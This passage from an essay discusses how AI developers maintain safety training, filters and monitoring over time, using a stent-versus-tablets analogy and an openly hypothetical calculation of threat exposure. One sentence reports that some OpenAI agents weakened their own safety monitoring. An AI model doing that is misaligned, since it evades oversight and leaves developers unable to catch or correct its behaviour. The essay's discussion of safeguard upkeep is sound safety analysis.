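Since the February change, the company can still pause, but it chooses whether to start a pause and when to end it. Eadicicco (2026) reports, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company's chief executive wrote in an essay published on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would limit the pace for everyone, which would address the worry about competitors. Anthropic's chief executive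 also reports that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work at the company. They could notice a lapse between two Risk Reports and, if they are free to do so, report it.

Upkeep can also fail without a decision by anyone in charge. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

### A single dose or continuing treatment

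A sirolimus stent carries a single dose of the drug that runs out after about two months, by which time it has prevented most of the early narrowing. Anti-clotting tablets work only while the patient keeps taking them.

Safety training resembles the single dose, and it can last if nobody retrains the model. Filters and monitoring are more like the tablets. Attacks on a popular model don't decline after a few months, so a developer who stops updating the filters can expect more attacks to succeed. Like the tablets, updates have side effects, since each one can block harmless requests or break something that worked.

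Better stents reduced the need for tablets, and a more durable first safeguard should likewise reduce the need for repairs. Its main benefit is probably less total time exposed to threats, rather than less labour. Suppose a filter meets 60 new threats a year, roughly Sangfor's pace, and each takes ten days to notice and one day to fix. The threats are then open for a combined 660 days. Halving the repair time would cut this total by 30 days. A first filter that already stops half of the threats would cut it by 330, because nobody has to notice or fix them. Halving the detection time would cut it by 300.

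These figures are invented, and they leave out the better filter's price, the delay it adds and the requests it refuses. A developer also can't be sure in advance which design will last. Engineers built the dissolving stent for better long-term results, but it did worse than the metal one. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, it therefore makes sense to release a reasonably strong safeguard and pay for good monitoring.

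A developer that publishes a model's weights can't update the copies people already have, so all the protection in those copies has to come from the safeguards built in before release.
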